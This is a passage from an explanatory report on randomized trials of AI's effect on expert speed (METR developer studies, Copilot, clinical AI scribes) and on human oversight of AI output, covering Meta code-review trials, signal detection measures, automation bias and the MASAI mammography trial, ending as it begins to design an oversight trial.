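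$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were, by chance, somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the main estimate corrects for this. The interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, so the evidence for a slowdown is about as strong as the evidence for the TimeInReview result in Meta's first trial.

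### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

Two of the five factors concern the developers. They were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their code very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The other three factors concern the AI's difficulties with these projects. The code was large and old, much of the knowledge needed to change it was unwritten, and the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took another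 4%. Meta's reviewers had complained about the same kind of checking.

The evidence counts against several easy reasons to dismiss the result. The developers mostly used what were then frontier models. Becker and colleagues found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Developers who already used a similar editor were also slowed down.

Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so part of the 19% slowdown may come from doing more than the task required. However, developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept a slower job in exchange for an easier one.

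These subset comparisons are all uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and Becker and colleagues call them speculative. They also warn against assuming that the slowdown extends to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate. 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

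The developers predicted reasonably well how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. But they misjudged how much time AI saved. To estimate that, a developer has to imagine doing the same task without AI. If prompting feels easier than typing, they may overestimate how long the task would have taken.

The trial also relied on self-reported hours, but developers reported how long they had just spent on a particular task, which is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Screen recordings provided a check for some tasks. If enthusiasm for AI had biased the reported hours, it would probably have made the AI tasks look shorter.

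Surveys rely on the harder kind of estimate. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed one.

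The survey answers may overstate even the gain in value. Looking back, the median respondent claimed a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running then, found that AI slowed developers down, though its participants were mostly different people doing different work. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also self-selected, since only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed took part.

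### The follow-up and the loss of the no-AI group

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write and test code for long stretches without help. The ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

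Taken at face value, the change since early 2025 is hard to attribute to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the first trial's result and the returning developers' result as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between them. But METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become, because the developers and tasks in the trial were no longer typical.

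METR first had trouble with recruitment, because participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI and a growing share of developers refused to. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

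Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 19.2 with it, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, even a perfect trial will measure a saving of 5%. But 66% may not be the right figure either, because without AI the developer might never have attempted the two long tasks.

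Developers who refuse to join or withhold tasks do so before the coin flip, so the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks but no longer represents the developers' work as a whole. Abandoning a task after the coin flip is a bigger problem because it makes the two groups different. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose each group has four tasks that would take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours without AI, and AI halves those times. The average is 4 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the ten-hour task in the no-AI group is abandoned, that group's average drops to 2 hours, and AI seems to save no time.

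Agents also made time hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for the 40 minutes it runs, and then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task took 15 minutes of the developer's attention and 55 minutes by the clock. If it would have taken 45 minutes by hand, AI saved 67% of the time by the first measure and added 22% by the second. Developers in the trial said they had difficulty reporting their time in such cases. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

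METR thinks the low estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This assumes that the developers and tasks with the highest expectations benefit most, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt, since its developers expected a speedup but were slowed down. However, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data, supports METR. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial saving before the coin flip. Developers seem to have identified the tasks that would benefit more, even if they exaggerated the gains. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speedup of 25%, far below the threefold gain that the typical survey respondent reported a few months later.

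### Six ways to replace the design

METR listed six alternatives in February 2026. Three modify the experiment, and the other three don't use a control group.

The most direct fix is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay people more to follow the rules. This would probably reduce refusals, but it gets more expensive as AI improves. If a task takes three times as long without AI, the experimenter has to pay for three times as many hours, and also pay more to persuade people to work without AI. Short experiments also tend to use short tasks, but agents may make the most difference on long ones.

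METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold individual tasks. But METR expects recruitment to suffer, because developers who dislike doing half of their tasks without AI will dislike doing all of them that way even more. The design also needs more developers, because differences between them no longer cancel out.

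METR has since tried giving all participants the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

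This avoids the problem of refusals, since nobody has to give up AI, and developers cannot withhold tasks they did not choose. But it measures one model's advantage over another, so the total effect of AI remains unknown. If Opus 4.6 made people slower than working by hand, which seems unlikely on a task like this, Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 and still save little time. Speeding up a script also has a clear numerical score, so an AI agent can check its own progress more easily than on most of an engineer's work.

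Researchers without a control group can study records of what people do with AI. Epoch AI, a research group that did this, points out that its estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would not have built all the same things. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code and also described the result as an upper bound. Counting output is no more reliable. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on a model of how code turns into useful research and does not come from a randomized trial.

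METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined several such sources, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. An organization's pace also depends on computing power and staff numbers, so this estimate cannot be converted into the speed of one expert.

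Questionnaires are cheap and can cover many kinds of work, but they record how fast people feel they work, which can differ from their measured speed. They may be more useful for tracking changes over time than for establishing the size of the effect. METR's survey report contains a better idea, though METR presents it as a way to improve a question about money. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests giving such answers real consequences by taking away people's access for a month with some probability. This would also create a randomly chosen group without AI, whose members had each named their price for giving it up.

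METR's remaining alternative is to test agents on their own. These evaluations measure what AI can do without a person, but not how much time it saves an expert who has to give instructions and check the result. According to another of METR's notes, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

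Setting fixed tasks and paying participants well seems the most promising way to get a new estimate of how experts' speed differs with and without AI. The estimate would cover only the chosen tasks, but participants couldn't withhold difficult ones, and a short trial would be easier on people who dislike working without AI.

### Earlier trials of coding assistants

Before METR's first trial, experiments had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. In a trial of GitHub Copilot that Peng and colleagues published in 2023, freelance programmers hired through Upwork wrote a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Copilot was then mainly an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code.

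Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most software work. Programmers could see the automated tests that their server had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. There was also no old code to understand and no maintainer with high standards to satisfy, so few of the difficulties that slowed METR's developers could arise.

In 2024, Paradis and colleagues published a trial run at Google that was closer to real work. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 96 full-time engineers did a complex task typical of a large company, with or without three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and one that turns plain English into code. Becker and colleagues cite a 21% speedup. So AI can help professional engineers on demanding work, even with tools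 older than those in METR's trial. But the researchers set the task, whereas METR's developers chose their own problems in code they had known for years.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied everyday work on a much larger scale. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers. Across the three experiments, which included 4,867 developers, those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. According to InfoQ (2024), the experiments took place in 2022 and 2023 with a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5.

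Cui and colleagues counted completed pull requests, which Meta calls diffs. If hours and the size of each change stayed the same, completing 26% more would mean spending 21% less time on each. But Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise the count without more work getting done, because developers may split their work into smaller pieces. The trials' entry in a public registry (Peng, 2024) dates from October 2024, more than a year after they ended, so it cannot show that the researchers chose this outcome in advance. Reviewers can also have more work when developers produce more code, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found longer review times at firms that adopted AI agents.

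Experience probably explains part of the difference between these trials and METR's. Gains were larger among less experienced developers in both Cui and colleagues' study and the Upwork trial. Better tools can't explain the difference, because the measured effect went from a large gain to a loss between 2022 and early 2025, while the AI improved. The trials also differed from METR's in task and outcome, and those differences would also favor larger gains, so the published results can't show how much each factor contributed. A trial could separate them by giving the same developers the same AI on both familiar and unfamiliar code.

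### Note-taking by physicians

Outside software, some of the best evidence comes from trials of AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. The doctor then reviews and edits the draft, much as a developer checks AI-written code.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. Compared with the control group, physicians assigned to Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot had a reduction of 1.7%, which was not significant (confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase).

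According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians with the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so only about 23 seconds of the reduction were due to Nabla. A before-and-after comparison without this control group would have overstated Nabla's effect by 18 seconds.

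Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 32% per visit, though physicians may have picked the visits where a scribe helps most.

As with METR's developers, the physicians' experience did not match the measured time. Those with DAX Copilot did not save a significant amount of time, but their task load score fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale (interval 8 to 72), a slightly larger drop than with Nabla. Their reports may still be accurate, because a tool can make work less tiring without making it faster. Whether a hospital should measure exhaustion or time therefore depends on whether it wants less exhausted doctors or more appointments in a day.

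*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) found a clearer time saving at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers randomly assigned 66 physicians and other clinicians to start using the scribe Abridge in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the control group. After the researchers removed extreme values, clinicians with the scribe spent about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) less on notes per eight-hour day, with an interval from 15 to 26 minutes. Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but that result was no longer significant without the extreme values.

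A much larger study without randomization found a similar saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes among 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Mass General Brigham quotes Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, as saying that savings of this size probably don't fully explain the accompanying fall in burnout.

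A staggered start would also help with METR's recruitment problem, because everybody eventually gets the AI and nobody has to give it up. But it works only while people are still waiting for the tool. Afshar and Baumann interviewed ten of their clinicians afterwards, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe. A trial that took it away would face the same refusals as METR's.

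### What the trials say about experts' speed now

The table puts the results in order of the AI systems' age. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| AI system | People and work | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Freelance programmers, a basic web server | 56% faster (21% to 89%) |
| GitHub Copilot based on GPT-3.5, 2022–2023 | 4,867 developers, everyday work | 26% more completed tasks (6% to 46%) |
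| Google's coding tools, 2024 or earlier | 96 Google engineers, one assigned task | 21% faster |
| Abridge, about 2024–2025 | 66 clinicians, medical notes | 20 minutes less per day (15 to 26) |
| Nabla, late 2024 | Physicians, medical notes | 9.5% less time (1.8% to 17.2%) |
| DAX Copilot, late 2024 | Physicians, medical notes | 1.7% less time (9.4% less to 5.9% more) |
| Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16 developers, their own projects | 19% more time (2% to 39%) |
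| Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, late 2025 | 10 returning developers, their own projects | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, late 2025 | 47 new developers, their own projects | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

None of these trials compares a model from the second half of 2026 with working without AI. The most recent randomized evidence is the pilot with Fable 5, whose comparison group had Opus 4.6. Multiplying the pilot's factor of 1.8 by the savings from late 2025 would give a nearly meaningless figure, because the tasks and people were different.

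The slowdown of early 2025 applies to developers who knew their code exceptionally well and used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and it should no longer be quoted as a fact about AI assistants in general. METR itself thinks that developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, and given the direction of the likely biases, that is the most reasonable reading of its second trial. The size of the speedup is unknown, and claims of a threefold gain are based on self-reports.

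Newer tools don't help every expert straight away either. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports an October study of engineers who worked with agents for two days at a company. Agents matched or beat working without AI on both days for only one task, which was writing a highly repetitive piece of code. The engineers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in code quality and readability narrowed by the second day.

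Meta's 5.5% slowdown, from GPT-4o patches in late 2024, is consistent with these findings because it concerns reviewers. An assistant can save its user time but slow down the colleague who has to check the result, so a trial that times only one of them will miss the effect on the other.

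## Does a slower review mean worse oversight?

A slower review doesn't by itself mean worse oversight, which here means a person checking work, including AI output, to find and stop errors. A reviewer may take longer because they are checking more carefully or because they have to read through unnecessary material, and you can't tell which from the recorded time. Meta has treated longer reviews as a harm in some of its trials and as a good sign in others.

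In the recommender trials, Rigby and colleagues guarded against a fall in TimeSpent, which could be a sign of rubber-stamping. The company SmartBear has recorded viewing time in its code review tool since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size. In the trials of AI patches, Maddila and colleagues guarded against a rise in TimeSpent. Each team chose the direction that suited the harm it had in mind, but a tool could cause both harms at once by tempting reviewers to skim the human code while giving them AI patches to read. The two effects could then cancel out, leaving TimeSpent unchanged.

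### A trial that aimed for deeper review

In another trial, Meta wanted more scrutiny. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that estimates each diff's risk of causing an incident in production. The five-week trial covered the riskiest 5% of diffs. The 7,981 diffs in the control group went through ordinary review. For each of the 7,813 in the treatment group, the software assigned an additional reviewer and warned diff authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could click past the warning if they gave a reason.

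| Outcome | Change with the new process | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Diffs abandoned (goal) | +13.09% | 0.01 |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold (goal) | +9.56% | below 0.005 |
| Versions per diff | +4.89% | below 0.005 |
| Comments | +6.18% | below 0.005 |
| Comments of 200 characters or more | +9% | below 0.005 |
| People commenting | +5.63% | below 0.005 |
| Rejections | no significant change | 0.44 |
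| Reviewers' years at Meta | +2.21% | below 0.005 |
| TimeSpent | +0.97% | below 0.005 |
| Time from publication to closure (guardrail) | +0.45% | 0.02 |

Paraspatki and colleagues conclude that the new process improved "proxy measures of review quality" while adding very little time. They acknowledge that none of these measures counts the defects or incidents that the extra scrutiny prevented.

Both goal metrics are open to other interpretations. A model produces the risk score, and authors who reworked a diff until it scored below the threshold no longer needed the additional reviewer. Some of that rework probably made the code safer, but authors in a hurry also had a reason to make whatever edit would lower the score. The p-value and sample size suggest that authors in the control group abandoned roughly 9% of their diffs, so a 13% increase is about one more diff in every hundred. That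 increase is good if those diffs had serious defects, but harmful if authors dropped sound changes because the process had become tiresome.

The 0.97% increase in time is also doubtful. Paraspatki and colleagues later ran a two-week trial on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5%, comparing the old way of choosing the additional reviewer with a new one that favours people who know the code and its author well. TimeSpent rose by 10.79% (p = 0.04), which implies a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points. The five-week trial had three times as many diffs, so its standard error should have been about 3 points, which would make a 0.97% change far from significant. The published p-value is only possible if the standard error was below 0.35 points. Paraspatki and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have analysed the logarithms of the times in the five-week trial, in which case "0.97%"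 could correspond to a much larger change in minutes.

In the two-week trial, a 10.79% increase in reviewing time was counted as an improvement. In the trial of AI patches, a 6.7% increase in reviewing time was one reason Meta withdrew the tool. The goals of the two-week trial were also ambiguous. The recommended reviewers made 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more diffs, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would also accept more diffs.

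### Four combinations of speed and errors caught

A change to the review process can make reviewers slower or faster, and it can lead them to catch more errors or fewer.

| | More errors caught | Fewer errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower** | The extra time may be paying for better checking. The question is whether the additional catches are worth it. | The change costs time and weakens oversight. Withdraw it. |
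| **Faster** | The change improves both. Launch it. | Reviewers are giving up accuracy for speed. This is tolerable only if the missed errors are minor. |

Meta's first trial of AI patches belongs in the top row, but nobody knows in which column, because Maddila and colleagues measured only time.

Review time is a poor guide to the quality of oversight. Maddila and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which Porter and colleagues found that more formal code inspections took longer without finding more defects, and that the reviewers' expertise mattered most. Perry and colleagues found that reviewers working separately caught as many defects as those who held meetings. But *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which looking longer at the faulty code was associated with finding more bugs. These findings are compatible,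 because time spent on the faulty lines may help even if a longer review as a whole does not.

### What collapsing the patches did to the checking of AI code

Meta treated reviewers' vetting of the AI patches as a burden, but the vetting also meant a second person checked the AI's code. After Meta collapsed the patches, reviewers had little reason left to vet them.

The automatic tests and the author's own judgement remained as checks. Applying a patch also creates a new version of the diff, which a reviewer may read before approving. Maddila and colleagues do not report how closely reviewers read those versions, or how many faulty patches got through in either trial.

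Authors applied patches at almost the same rate in both trials, so about as much AI code probably went into the diffs after the change as before. Reviewers may never have stopped many bad patches, in which case Meta lost little by hiding them. Or authors may have kept applying patches that a reviewer would have objected to. Suppose that in each trial authors applied 1,000 patches, 30 of which had a fault that the automatic tests missed. If reviewers caught 15 of the faults when the patches were visible and 6 when they were collapsed, then 15 faults reached production in the first trial and 24 in the second. That increase would be consistent with the review times and acceptance rates Meta published.

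Maddila and colleagues argue that the new display rightly returns the burden of fixing code to its author. This is reasonable for writing the fix but less convincing for checking it, because code review is meant to have someone else examine code that already satisfies its author.

### Measures that count errors

To measure oversight, researchers need work whose errors are known, usually because they put the errors there themselves. The most basic measure is the hit rate, the share of known errors that reviewers catch. It can mislead on its own, since a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. Researchers therefore also need the false alarm rate, the share of sound work that reviewers flag.

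A hit rate also doesn't reflect how serious the missed defects are. A reviewer who catches nine misleading comments and misses one security hole has a hit rate of 90%, but has let through the only defect that could do much harm. An experimenter can report hit rates separately for minor and serious defects, or weight each defect by the damage it would cause.

Review time is still useful when divided by the number of defects caught. Suppose a review takes 60 minutes and catches three defects, or 20 minutes per defect. With a new tool, it takes 66 minutes and catches four, or 16.5 minutes per defect. Meta's guardrails would show a 10% slowdown, even though reviewers are finding defects at a faster rate.

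### Telling good code from bad, and being willing to object

If reviewers become more reluctant to object, they will flag sound code less often, but they will also miss more defects. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure this reluctance separately from the ability to tell faulty work from sound work.

In the theory's simplest model, each section of code arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. For sound code, suspicion follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For defective code the spread is the same but the mean is higher, by a distance called $d'$ ("d-prime"). The reviewer flags every section whose suspicion exceeds some threshold. The two rates then determine the distance:

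$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z(p)$ is the value below which a proportion $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.95) \approx 1.64$. A reviewer who flags at random has equal hit and false alarm rates, so their $d'$ is 0.

Suppose that reviewers without an AI assistant catch 60% of defects and wrongly flag 10% of sound sections, while reviewers with the assistant catch 50% and wrongly flag 5%:

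$$d'_{\text{without}} = 0.25 - (-1.28) \approx 1.53, \qquad d'_{\text{with}} = 0 - (-1.64) = 1.64$$

The reviewers with the assistant catch fewer defects because their threshold for objecting has risen from 1.28 to 1.64. They are no worse at telling defective code from sound code. If they lowered the threshold until they again flagged 10% of sound sections, they would catch about 64% of defects. A manager who saw only the lower hit rate might withdraw the assistant, even though encouraging reviewers to speak up might be enough.

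The reluctance still lets more defects through. Among 1,000 sections, 100 of them defective, reviewers without the assistant catch 60 defects and raise 90 false alarms, while reviewers with it catch 50 and raise 45. With the assistant, reviewers therefore miss ten more defects and raise 45 fewer false alarms. That is an improvement only if a missed defect does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, and in most safety-critical work it does far more. An experimenter who reported only $d'$ would overlook this harm.

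Estimates of $d'$ are also noisy. If each group reviewed those 1,000 sections once, the standard error of the difference in $d'$ between the groups would be about 0.2, so the difference of 0.11 would not be evidence that the assistant had improved reviewers' judgement.

### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

An AI assistant can also change where people look. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking things yourself. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or miss an error because the system did not point it out.

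Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, looked for such effects in 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers placed 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that listed every placed issue. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

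| | From scratch | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (mean) | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

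GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the placed issues on average. Developers working from scratch found half of the issues. If they had kept GPT-4's findings and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached 50%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to bias, because developers tended to stay with the lines the AI had commented on. Developers commented on 484 different lines across all the reviews from scratch, compared with 371 when they started from GPT-4's review.

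The 71% figure is based on the assumption that GPT-4 and the developers found issues independently of each other. If GPT-4 mostly found easy issues that the developers would have noticed anyway, the developers could have searched as hard as ever and still ended up at 50%. The narrower range of lines suggests that they searched less widely, but the experiment can't show how many defects they missed as a result.

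The extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly unimportant. Two developers from outside the study rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the placed issues and 1.6 for the extra ones. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs, including one that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. The programs had four placed issues on average, so finding half of them took roughly 21 minutes per issue from scratch and 28 minutes with GPT-4's review, but the difference in total time was not significant.

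The equal hit rates are weak evidence that GPT-4's review made no difference, because each condition had only 24 reviews. The published regression implies a 95% interval from half to twice the odds of finding a placed issue without AI. If the hit rate without AI were 50%, this interval would correspond to a hit rate of about 33% to 66% with GPT-4's review.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the complete review is now the more relevant comparison. Developers who received it kept nearly everything in it and saved no time, apparently because they checked each comment against the code. But every listed issue was real, so the experiment could not test whether they would have caught a false one.

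Reviewers may check a better AI less carefully. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) assume that people trust more accurate models more, so a wrong output does more harm when it comes from a better model. They do not show that this is true, but they describe how data from a randomized trial could refute it.

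If they are right, oversight can weaken while results improve. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 patches and reviewers catch half, so 50 get through. A better AI makes only 20 errors, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 4, so 16 get through. The code is better, but reviewers now catch 20% of the AI's errors instead of 50%. An experimenter who counted only the remaining errors would miss this decline, which would become dangerous if the AI were later given harder work and made more errors.

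However, people sometimes spend longer checking code when they are told AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files, all written by people before AI coding tools became common. Some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool for some participants but not for others. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. The AI label alone can therefore lengthen a review, which may have contributed to the slowdown at Meta.

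Khojah and colleagues placed faults in the files to make the files realistic, but they did not count how many faults the participants found. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the extra attention improved the checking.

### Fewer readings and missed cancers in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden measured both the reviewers' workload and the errors they missed. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with an AI system called Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

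The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the AI's marks on suspicious spots only at the end of the reading. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code review, with the AI's comments appearing only after the reviewer has finished.

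Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248) than in the control group (109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. That is one cancer per 181 readings with AI and one per 419 without. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups (ratio 1.01, interval 0.91 to 1.11). Hernström and colleagues counted readings rather than minutes, but each reading with AI would have had to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving in time.

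Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, because some of the cancers it finds would have caused no symptoms for years, or ever. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin that the researchers had set in advance.

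Sensitivity, the medical term for the hit rate, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, which means a false alarm rate of 1.5%. These figures give a $d'$ of about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without. Since the false alarm rates were equal, a greater readiness to call women back does not explain the higher hit rate.

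However, the evidence that AI reduced missed cancers is weaker than the sensitivity figures suggest. Gommers and colleagues' rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Apart from chance, most of the 65 additional cancers in the AI group would presumably otherwise have surfaced after the two years or not at all. Finding them may still be valuable, since many were small invasive tumours that doctors can treat early. The trial gives firmer evidence that 44% fewer readings did not raise the rate of missed cancers by more than about 18%.

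These figures measure how the radiologists and the AI performed together. A more direct measure of human oversight would be how often a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk, which the figures do not include. When the AI gave a low score, only one radiologist, instead of two, read the scan and had the chance to correct it.

The result may not carry over to code review. A 2026 review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion*, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in perceptual tasks, such as spotting a tumour in an image, rather than in open-ended reasoning. Code review is closer to open-ended reasoning, because the reviewer has to work out what a program is meant to do before judging whether it does it. MASAI's researchers could also use Sweden's cancer registry to find missed cancers later, but there is no similar register of the defects that code reviewers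 overlook.

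## How would a trial of human oversight be run?

To measure oversight of code, experimenters have to plant defects and count how many the reviewers catch. They can otherwise keep most of Meta's design, including random assignment and a control group without AI.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that writes code, and a human reviewer checks every diff from the agent before it can merge. The company is considering an AI assistant for these reviewers, a second model that reads each diff and comments on suspicious lines. The assistant may point out defects that people would miss, but reviewers may also stop looking once they have read its comments. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

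### The question and the three arms

Experimenters can make their question precise by writing the sentence that will report the result, leaving only the numbers blank. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template. The company could write: "Among engineers reviewing agent-written diffs, showing the assistant's comments changed the share of planted defects caught by __ percentage points (95% interval __ to __), compared with no assistant, over nine weeks."

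The trial has three arms:

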